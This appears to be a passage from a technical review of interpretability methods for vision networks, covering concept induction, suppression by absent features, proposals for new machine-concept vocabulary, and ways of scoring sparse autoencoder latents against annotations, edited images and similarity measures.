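The describing model may also have learned the same misleading associations as the network it describes. Suppose that captions for photographs of bird feeders usually mention hummingbirds. CLIP might then match an empty feeder with "hummingbird", and a unit that responds only to feeders would be labelled "hummingbird". A generated picture of a hummingbird might well include a feeder, so the label could also pass LINE's test.

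### A larger hierarchy and a snowy mountain

Another way to enlarge the vocabulary is to connect the annotations to a large hierarchy of classes. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) uses a hierarchy built from Wikipedia. Concept induction searches such a hierarchy for a logical expression that fits one set of examples but not another.

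An InceptionV3 network was trained to sort pictures from the SUN2012 dataset into ten kinds of scene, and a layer of 64 units was examined. For each unit, one set contained pictures with an activation of at least 80 per cent of the maximum, and a second contained those at or below 20 per cent. The search was for the expression with the highest coverage, the share of pictures in the two sets that it places correctly.

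To test a name for a unit, the researchers collected up to 100 pictures of the named thing from Google Images and ran 80 per cent of them through the network. They counted the name as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of those pictures activated the unit. They confirmed names for 32 of the 64 units.

| Unit | Name | Pictures of the named thing that activate it | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
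| 0 | Snowy mountain | 95.0% | 52.6% |
| 9 | Field | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| 23 | Fence | 98.8% | 77.9% |
| 47 | Crosswalk | 81.3% | 23.4% |

The rule for confirming a name does not use the last column, so a unit that is active on every picture would pass with any name. Sen Sarma and colleagues also tested statistically whether each unit responds more strongly to its named concept than to other pictures, and 29 of the 32 units passed. But a unit can pass that test and still respond to many other things.

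Unit 0 is more specific to snowy mountains than the 52.6 per cent figure suggests. One passage in the paper seems to define that column as activity in other units, but the published medians fit the reading used here and suggest that the column counts any activation above zero. In the pictures set aside for the statistical test, the median activation was 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for other pictures. The mean for other pictures was 1.22, so at most about a fifth of them could have reached 5.99. A higher cut-off would therefore separate snowy mountains from other pictures much better than zero does.

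The high coverage of 0.986 for this name is weak evidence because coverage leaves out every picture with an activation between 20 and 80 per cent of the maximum. Coverage is also a form of plain accuracy, which is misleading when one set is much larger than the other. If 10 pictures were in the first set and 600 in the second, an expression that fitted no picture would have a coverage of 600/610, or 0.98.

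The hierarchy also adds less than its size suggests. The search represents each picture only by the annotated objects whose names exactly match a class in the hierarchy. It can therefore move from an annotated object to a broader class, but no hierarchy would let it detect steam in a picture if nobody had annotated it.

Six of the 32 confirmed units are labelled "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise. The units may respond to snow, to peaks or to white areas under a blue sky. Distinguishing these possibilities would require pictures of snowy streets and bare mountains, and adding words to the vocabulary would not supply them.

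### Units driven by what is absent

Some units depend on things absent from the pictures that activate them most. Suppose a unit adds 5 for a Border Collie's coat and subtracts 4 for a Leonberger's snout, and a ReLU then sets negative totals to zero.

| Picture | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Border Collie | 5 | 5 |
| Border Collie beside a Leonberger | 1 | 1 |
| Leonberger | −4 | 0 |
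| Car | 0 | 0 |

The picture with the highest activation shows only a Border Collie, so a method that describes the top pictures would return "Border Collie". After the ReLU, the Leonberger looks as irrelevant as the car. A "Leonberger" label in the dataset would not help a researcher who looked only at these post-ReLU values on pictures of single dogs.

*What is Missing?* defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to a picture lowers the unit's activation. To look for this effect in ImageNet classifiers, the researchers searched the validation pictures for the 48-by-48-pixel patches that gave each unit its lowest values before the ReLU. They pasted these patches into a corner of the 100 pictures that activated the unit most. For comparison, they also pasted in random patches and the patches that activated the unit most.

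| Patch added | Mean activation, VGG-19 | Mean activation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered activation significantly more than random patches did for all 512 units tested in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 in a vision transformer, which has a different design from the other two.

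These counts are less surprising than they look, because nearly any unit with some negative weights will have patches that lower its activation, and the researchers chose the patches for that effect. Their definition also counts any family of patterns with the same effect on a unit as a "concept", whether or not people would recognise it. The patches are more interesting as evidence for the earlier observation that features of a closely related class can suppress a unit, as Leonberger features seemed to do for a unit that supports "Border Collie". This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers selected three of the eight patches for each example by hand, and the full sets were more mixed.

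Mu and Andreas's formulas can include NOT, but this does not solve the problem, because "NOT dog" means only that the unit's active regions do not overlap with dogs. When the researchers pasted in patches of the concepts that followed NOT, activation fell no more than it did with random patches.

Suppression also affects the network's answers, though probably much less than a first test suggested. The researchers took each correctly classified picture, found the unit that mattered most to the answer and pasted that unit's least activating patches around the border. The answer changed 84 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch can also add evidence for a different answer, as a Leonberger's snout does for a Leonberger. When the researchers prevented every unit's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress, the answer changed 8.2 per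 cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches.

A network can use the absence of a feature as evidence, and overlooking this can matter in practice. In one experiment, researchers trained skin-cancer classifiers on pictures in which every benign mole had a coloured patch beside it. They then applied a standard correction that discourages a network from treating the patch as evidence that a mole is benign. The corrected network recognised 88 per cent of cancers without a patch but only 17 per cent of those with one, so it was still treating the lack of a patch as a sign of cancer. Discouraging both uses of the patch raised the recognition rate for cancers with a patch to 43 per cent.

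### New words for machine concepts

Adding labels will not help if people have no words for the network's categories. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this is usually the case. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept, and propose inventing words for the machine's concepts.

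Researchers once found a unit in a language model whose activation followed the sentiment of a text, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Partly to guard against confirmation bias, Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet found. By the same reasoning, we would say that unit 150 responds to "airplane-M", and its errors would be clues to what that word means.

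Their other reason is convenience. Someone without the word "house" could still describe a house, but doing so every time would be tedious, and they could not form words such as "houseboat". A useful new word has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative.

The evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues cite a study that extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. In their own experiments, they trained new words into a language model, including one that stood for the model's own idea of a good answer. When prompted for answers that were extremely good in this sense, the model rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when prompted for the opposite. This suggests that a new word can capture something about a model's preferences, but it does not test whether people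 can learn what an image classifier's units respond to.

Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that existing language is enough, because we cannot understand what we cannot describe. They accept that a long description may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be too cumbersome to use. This is a good reply for concepts that people can describe at length, but it does not help with a concept that nobody can describe.

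Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take up that harder case. They hold that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts its audience already has, and that an explanation should compress what happens into a form people can understand. People may come to understand some machine concepts with effort or a good translation, but others might be "alien concepts", which no one could ever put in human terms. If a network relied heavily on these, they argue, interpretability might fail. They conjecture instead that people can understand most of what matters in such systems, but they offer no argument for this.

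The two positions are closer than they first appear, since under both, people can learn new concepts and a name alone explains nothing. "Unit 150" already refers to the unit precisely, so replacing it with an invented word would add no information unless people could learn when to apply the word.

Researchers could test this by showing people pictures that do and do not activate a unit, teaching them a new word for the difference, and asking them to predict the unit's response to pictures they have not seen. If people succeeded where predictions based on the best existing label failed, that would justify adding the new word to the vocabulary. Non-robust features would be the hardest case, because a person could learn a word for one and still be unable to see it in a picture.

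## Annotated concepts as a test for sparse autoencoders

Even a complete vocabulary would not give every unit a sensible name, because some units respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit in CLIP that responds to objects ranging from mobile phones to rulers. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

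Suppose a layer has two units but must represent three features, "dog", "wheel" and "striped". It could use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first unit would be high for dogs and low for wheels and stripes. Rotating the layer would not separate the three features, since a layer with two units can have only two perpendicular directions.

thezvi's blog post *I Can See Everything* quotes Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who estimated in late 2026 that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activations separately, have one main job. That estimate concerns a language model and leaves open how clean the units of image networks are.

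### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find overlapping directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. They call each learned feature a latent and the whole set a dictionary. For a picture with activations *x*, the SAE computes

*z* = σ(*W*₁(*x* − *b*)) and *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

Here *z* lists the activations of the latents, *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x*, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many latents to zero. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* to minimise

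‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises latent activity, and λ sets the balance between them. TopK autoencoders instead keep only the *K* most active latents for each picture.

In the two-unit layer, an SAE could learn the three directions as its latents. A wheel of strength 2 gives activations of (−1, 1.73), whose dot products with the three directions are −1 for "dog", 2 for "wheel" and −1 for "striped". ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and twice the "wheel" direction gives back the original activations. Recovery is worse when features occur together. A striped wheel with both features at strength 2 has activations of (−2, 0), and the same calculation gives only 1 for "wheel" and 1 for "striped". The method therefore relies on most features being absent from most pictures.

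Training uses no labels, so the latents have numbers instead of names, and researchers must again find out what each one responds to. The latents may not correspond to single words either. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists three known problems. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several latents, so "dog" might become a separate latent for each breed. In feature absorption, a general latent doesn't respond to cases that a more specific latent covers, so a "bird" latent might be inactive on owls. In feature composition, concepts that occur together merge into one latent.

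### Matching latents to annotations

Klotz and colleagues used human annotations to test SAEs. They ran images from CUB and COCO through CLIP and through DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. They then trained SAEs of four designs, with between 128 and 4,096 latents, on the resulting activations. They used CUB's 312 attributes and 80 of COCO's object categories as the reference concepts.

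They counted a latent as active on a picture if its activation was above zero. The simplest match for an attribute was the latent with the highest F1, which combines precision and hit rate. To allow for feature splitting, they also let up to three latents stand for one attribute, counting the group as active whenever any member was. They built each group step by step:

1. Start with the pictures that carry the label.
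2. Choose the latent that best matches them.
3. Set aside the pictures on which that latent is active, and choose the latent that best matches the labelled pictures that remain.
4. Stop when another latent would not raise the group's F1, or when the group has three members.

The selection score in steps 2 and 3 can favour precision over hit rate, since other members can supply the hits that one latent misses. The score is F_β = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is hit rate. A β below 1 gives precision more weight, and a β of 0.5 generally gave the best matches.

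Take eight invented pictures of yellow birds, five of which carry the label "yellow belly", and three latents.

| Latent | Active on | F1 | F0.5 | F0.5 after setting aside A's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three of the labelled pictures | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| B | The other two labelled pictures | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| C | All eight pictures | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

When the procedure selects latents by F1, it picks C. Because C covers every labelled picture, the procedure stops there, with an F1 of 0.77. When it selects by F0.5, it picks A and then B, which together match the label perfectly.

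A perfect match does not show that A and B respond to bellies. They could respond to two species that happen to have yellow bellies, and every number in the table would be the same. Mu and Andreas's formulas have the same weakness when they join labels with OR.

Joining latents this way also cannot repair every kind of splitting. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" split between a latent for stripes and a latent for the belly region. A group that is active when either latent is active would respond to almost every bird with a visible belly. To pick out striped bellies, the group would have to be active only when both latents are, which the procedure does not allow.

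A larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, so its best match will score higher even by chance. Klotz and colleagues confirmed this with untrained SAEs, whose scores rose steadily with size. They therefore subtracted an untrained SAE's score, obtained by the same procedure, when comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

### Pictures that differ in one attribute

To test whether the matched latents follow the attribute itself, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. Bader and colleagues' SUB has birds with unusual attributes, but it does not show the same bird before and after a change. For the new dataset, synCUB, an image-editing model changed one attribute of a real CUB photograph, such as making a solid breast spotted, guided by a second photograph that showed the new attribute. For synCOCO, the model removed every instance of one kind of object,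 such as umbrellas, from a COCO scene. The researchers did not add objects, because additions such as a car in a dining room would look too unlike the training pictures.

Editing often failed. People checked every pair in the final synCOCO, which contains only 2,534 of the 9,000 generated pairs. For synCUB, they checked only the pairs that a classifier flagged, and kept 2,933 of 3,063. In a later blind check, they rejected 21 per cent of a sample of flagged pairs and 11 per cent of unflagged ones. A tenth or more of the synCUB pairs may therefore contain a bad edit.

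The score for a set of pairs is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in the group of latents matched to the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the average change in the group matched to the removed one. Suppose 100 edits turn solid breasts into striped ones. If the "striped" group becomes active in 30 pairs and inactive in 5, Δ_add is 0.25. If the "solid" group becomes inactive in 20 pairs and active in 10, Δ_rem is −0.10, and the score is 0.35. A perfect score is 2 for synCUB, but 1 for synCOCO, where objects are only removed.

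This test exposes latents that respond to a species or a setting. In one SAE, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one of them had no visible ball and no ball label. If that latent responds to tennis in general, it should stay active after an edit removes the ball.

The test is less good at exposing latents that are too broad. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts. An edit that turned a brown back orange would probably activate them, so they could score well without being specific to the back. Klotz and colleagues measured such side effects separately and found that an edit changed the state of the groups for untouched attributes 12 per cent of the time in synCOCO and 21 per cent in synCUB. They consider this low, but with about 310 untouched attributes, an average edit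 to a bird changes the state of about 65 groups. Many of those changes may come from shared latents, such as one for "yellow" that is used for the crown, the throat and the belly.

### Which scores detect training

Any useful score should be higher for a trained SAE than for one with random weights. Klotz and colleagues compared their two scores with three others. Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score measures how similar the pictures that activate a latent are to one another. FMS uses a predictor trained to identify labelled concepts from the latents. CKNNA measures whether pictures that are close together in the network's activations are also close together in the SAE's activations.

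| Score | Trained SAEs compared with an untrained one |
|---|---|
| Match with annotations | Clearly higher |
| Response to edits | Much higher, with the untrained SAE near zero |
| Monosemanticity score | Little difference |
| FMS | Little difference on CUB, but a clear one on COCO |
| CKNNA | Lower |

The CKNNA result probably arises because random weights preserve distances between pictures quite well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues designed for single latents. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge this when they average the score over a whole SAE. The comparison is also only a minimum test. The untrained SAE still received activations from a trained network, so the comparison does not show how much of the match depends on what CLIP or DINOv2 learned.

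Every SAE matched the annotations much less closely than linear probes on the same activations did, so the activations carry much more information about the attributes than a few latents recover. The probes had the advantage of learning their weights from the labels, whereas the matching procedure could only choose among existing latents.

### Better matches, worse responses

For some designs, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but responded less well to edits. The table shows the results for CLIP and the bird pictures. BatchTopK shares its limit on active latents across a batch of pictures, Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

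| Design | Match with CUB attributes | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best with 512 latents | Follows the match closely |
| Matryoshka | Best with 256 latents | Follows the match closely |
| TopK | Best with 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| JumpReLU | Rises from 256 to 4,096 latents | Roughly stable for groups of latents |

On COCO, the match improved with dictionary size for all four designs and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the response to edits declined for TopK and BatchTopK, and for JumpReLU at the largest size, while Matryoshka's kept improving up to 2,048 latents. The decline was milder with DINOv2, so it depends on the network as well as dictionary size. Across all the SAEs, a better match correlated with a better response on the bird pictures, but on COCO the correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative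 for single latents.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries. This fits poorly with the original reason for using SAEs. CLIP's layer has more than 512 activations per picture, so the best dictionaries for two of the designs were smaller than the layer they were supposed to decompose.

One possible cause of the decline is that larger dictionaries contain more latents for particular species and settings. Three species latents can match "striped breast" on ordinary photographs, but none needs to change when the stripes are edited out. A less worrying possibility is that "striped breast" has split into one latent for sparrows, one for thrushes and so on. A group of three such latents would miss an edited bird of a fourth kind, even if each latent responds to stripes. Either way, the group doesn't reliably detect striped breasts in general, but only the first explanation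 makes the label wrong for each latent. Testing each latent on edits to the birds it normally responds to would distinguish the two explanations.

The edits could also lower every SAE's score, because edited pictures differ subtly from photographs. Klotz and colleagues' bird classifier had an F1 of 0.58 on the originals and 0.42 on the edited pictures. But this would explain why larger SAEs score lower only if narrower latents are more sensitive to the differences.

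The result matters for any argument that relies on matching labels, including those about single units and concept vectors. IoU, F1, correlation and top-image precision all measure agreement on pictures in which the concept appears alongside the things it usually occurs with. The TopK dictionary with the best match followed the attributes less well than a smaller one did, although researchers normally assume that a higher score on such pictures is at least a step towards a better description.

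For unit 150, the equivalent test would be to remove airplanes from photographs of runways and add them to photographs of empty runways. If the unit's activation fell when an airplane was removed and rose when one was added, that would be much better evidence that the unit responds to airplanes than a few more points of accuracy on ImageNet. It would still not show whether the scene classifier uses the unit.

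### Scores without concept labels

Because annotation is expensive and incomplete, several researchers have tried to measure whether a latent is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept, without identifying the concept. Pach and colleagues use a separate network (usually DINOv2) to measure the similarity of every pair of pictures, then average the similarities, weighting each by the product of the latent's activations on the pair. Suppose a latent has activations of 1, 1 and 0.5 on three pictures. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the third. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is (0.9 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.6.

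The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a latent equally active on 10 identical-looking pictures out of 1,000 would score 0.00009 instead of 1. The published scores go up to 1, so they must come from dividing by the total weight.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 pictures that most strongly activated each of two latents or units and asked which set looked more alike. The majority agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement ranged from 55.7 per cent when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other to 93.5 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

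By this measure, SAEs were a large improvement on CLIP's own units. In CLIP's last layer, the best unit scored 0.01, and the best latent of a Matryoshka SAE of the same width scored 0.82. About 90 per cent of the latents in that SAE scored higher than the original units. With 64 times as many latents, the best score was 1.

A score near 1 can mean that a latent is very narrow. One of the highest-scoring latents responded to close-up pictures of koalas. A perfect "striped" latent would respond to zebras, shirts and deckchairs, which look quite different, so it would score lower than a latent that responds only to one photograph and its near-duplicates. The study with people has the same bias, because participants judged similarity, and only among the pictures that activated a latent most strongly.

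The score also depends heavily on the network used to measure similarity, as Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. The average similarity between two random pictures is 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 (another image-text model) and 0.07 with DINOv3. A latent equally active on every picture would therefore score 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. Real latents also scored highest with CLIP, followed by BLIP2 and then DINOv3.

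Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative that needs no outside network. It measures the similarity of two pictures by dividing the number of latents active on both by the number active on either. If one picture activates latents 3, 8 and 20 and another activates 3, 8 and 41, they share two of four latents, so their similarity is 0.5. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of pictures that activate it. When DINOv3 supplied both the activations and the similarity judgements, the new score mostly agreed with the older one, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. With CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

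This alternative measures how consistently concepts appear together as much as how consistently a latent responds to one concept. Filus and Pokuciński expect a latent for bird wings to score well partly because beaks and feathers tend to appear with wings. A latent for hummingbird feeders could score well for the same reason, and it would be impossible to tell from the score whether the latent responded to the feeder, the bird or both.

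### Label purity

*SPARC* uses labels without choosing a concept beforehand. In the paper, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) train one shared dictionary for several networks, so that the same latents are active in each network for a given picture. To check what a latent responds to, they take the pictures that activate it most and find the most common label among them. Label purity is the proportion of these pictures that have that label. The labels come from Open Images, where a picture can have many labels.

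The table compares the average purity of the latents on CLIP activations with that of USAE, an earlier method for sharing a dictionary between networks.

| Pictures counted | SPARC | USAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Top 100 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| All | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Label purity is top-image precision with the label chosen after seeing the images, which makes high values easier to reach, especially with few images and many labels. A latent that responds to nothing in particular could also have fairly high purity if one label applies to a large share of the dataset. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues warn that purity can neither prove nor rule out that a latent represents a concept. They use the score mainly to compare two methods under the same labels, which is reasonable as long as neither method's latents favour common labels.

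A second test in the same study gave weaker results. For each of 432 labels, the researchers found the single latent that best predicted it over a whole sample of pictures. The average loss for SPARC on CLIP's activations was 0.535, compared with 0.693 for guessing on balanced labels. A classifier would get the same loss as SPARC by always giving the correct answer a probability of 59 per cent. The best latent for a typical label therefore predicts it only a little better than chance, even though the ten pictures that activate a latent most strongly can share a label 80 per cent of the time on average.

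### Scores that disagree

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues compared several common scores with one based on written descriptions. They divided each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and had a model caption every square. They then gave a language model the captions from five pictures that strongly activated a latent, along with the latent's activation on each square, and the model wrote a description of what the latent responded to. It then used that description to predict the activations on the squares of ten other pictures, five that strongly activated the latent and five random ones. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

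When they shuffled the captions, the average score in one test fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depend on what the squares show. They also asked 16 people to do the same task for two latents, which seemed to respond to branches and water. Over 14 pictures, people's scores and the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the agreement could be weak or strong. Two latents are also too few to validate the method in general.

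Chiaburu and colleagues then scored 27 combinations of SAE design, network and dataset. All reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89 to 99 per cent of the variance, but the measures of interpretability gave conflicting results. The table shows the combinations with the highest and lowest values on each measure. The MP design selects latents one after another.

| SAE, network and pictures | Variance reconstructed | Monosemanticity score | Description score |
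|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ViT, CUB | 96% | 0.106 (highest) | 0.16 |
| MP, SigLIP, ImageNet subset | 96% | 0.0004 (lowest) | 0.32 |
| MP, DINOv2, ImageNet subset | 98% | 0.001 | 0.43 (highest) |
| TopK, ViT, CUB | 95% | 0.058 | 0.02 (lowest) |

Across all 27, neither the monosemanticity score nor the description score correlated more strongly than 0.6 with the other, or with any measure of reconstruction, sparsity or dictionary geometry. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind can establish that an SAE is interpretable, and support calls to test explanations against known answers.

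Some of the disagreement may come from the comparison itself. For every network and design, the monosemanticity score was highest on CUB, probably because any two pictures of birds look fairly similar, so the score varies with the dataset for reasons unrelated to the SAE. The scores were also far below those of Pach and colleagues, which Chiaburu and colleagues link to training on small patches instead of whole pictures. If they used the formula as printed, dividing by the number of pairs would also lower the scores, most of all for designs with few active latents. The description score depends on captions that leave out visual detail, so a low value may reflect a poor caption rather than a poor latent.

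The study gives good reason to distrust the alternatives to a score based on human annotations. But it did not test such a score, so it does not show that one based on matching CUB's attributes would agree any better with people's judgements of a latent.

### Whether annotations are the right standard

Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with concepts that people understand, and use annotations as a practical substitute for asking people about every latent. The strongest argument for this standard is that it is independent of the SAE. Certain CUB pictures were labelled "striped breast" before anyone trained an SAE on them, so others can check the claim that a latent represents this attribute, find mistakes in the labels, and edit the stripes out of the pictures. The similarity scores can't be checked this way because they don't refer to any particular concept.

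However, the definition makes human agreement depend partly on what the annotators listed. A latent that responded perfectly to steam would not raise an SAE's score on COCO, which has no label for it. Klotz and colleagues accept that unmatched latents may represent low-level or background features that matter to the network. Labelling errors and rare attributes also cause problems. Among the strongest pictures for "striped breast", the researchers found birds with visible stripes that the annotators had not labelled as striped. None of the four strongest pictures for "purple underparts" showed any, and the researchers suspect that CUB has too few examples for an SAE to learn the feature.

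Methods that avoid annotations replace these limits with those of another model. CLIP's vocabulary, DINOv2's similarity measure and a captioning model's word choices are all harder to inspect than a list of attributes. Annotations are therefore better for testing a specific claim, such as that a latent responds to striped breasts, especially when they are accompanied by edited pictures. They are less suited to grading a whole SAE, because an average over CUB's attributes measures how well the dictionary covers a list written to describe birds.

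Researchers can also use the two approaches in sequence. If a latent matches no annotation but the pictures that activate it most strongly all seem to show steam, they can label new pictures for steam and then edit the steam out of some of them. This is manageable for one latent, but much less so for the thousands in a large dictionary.
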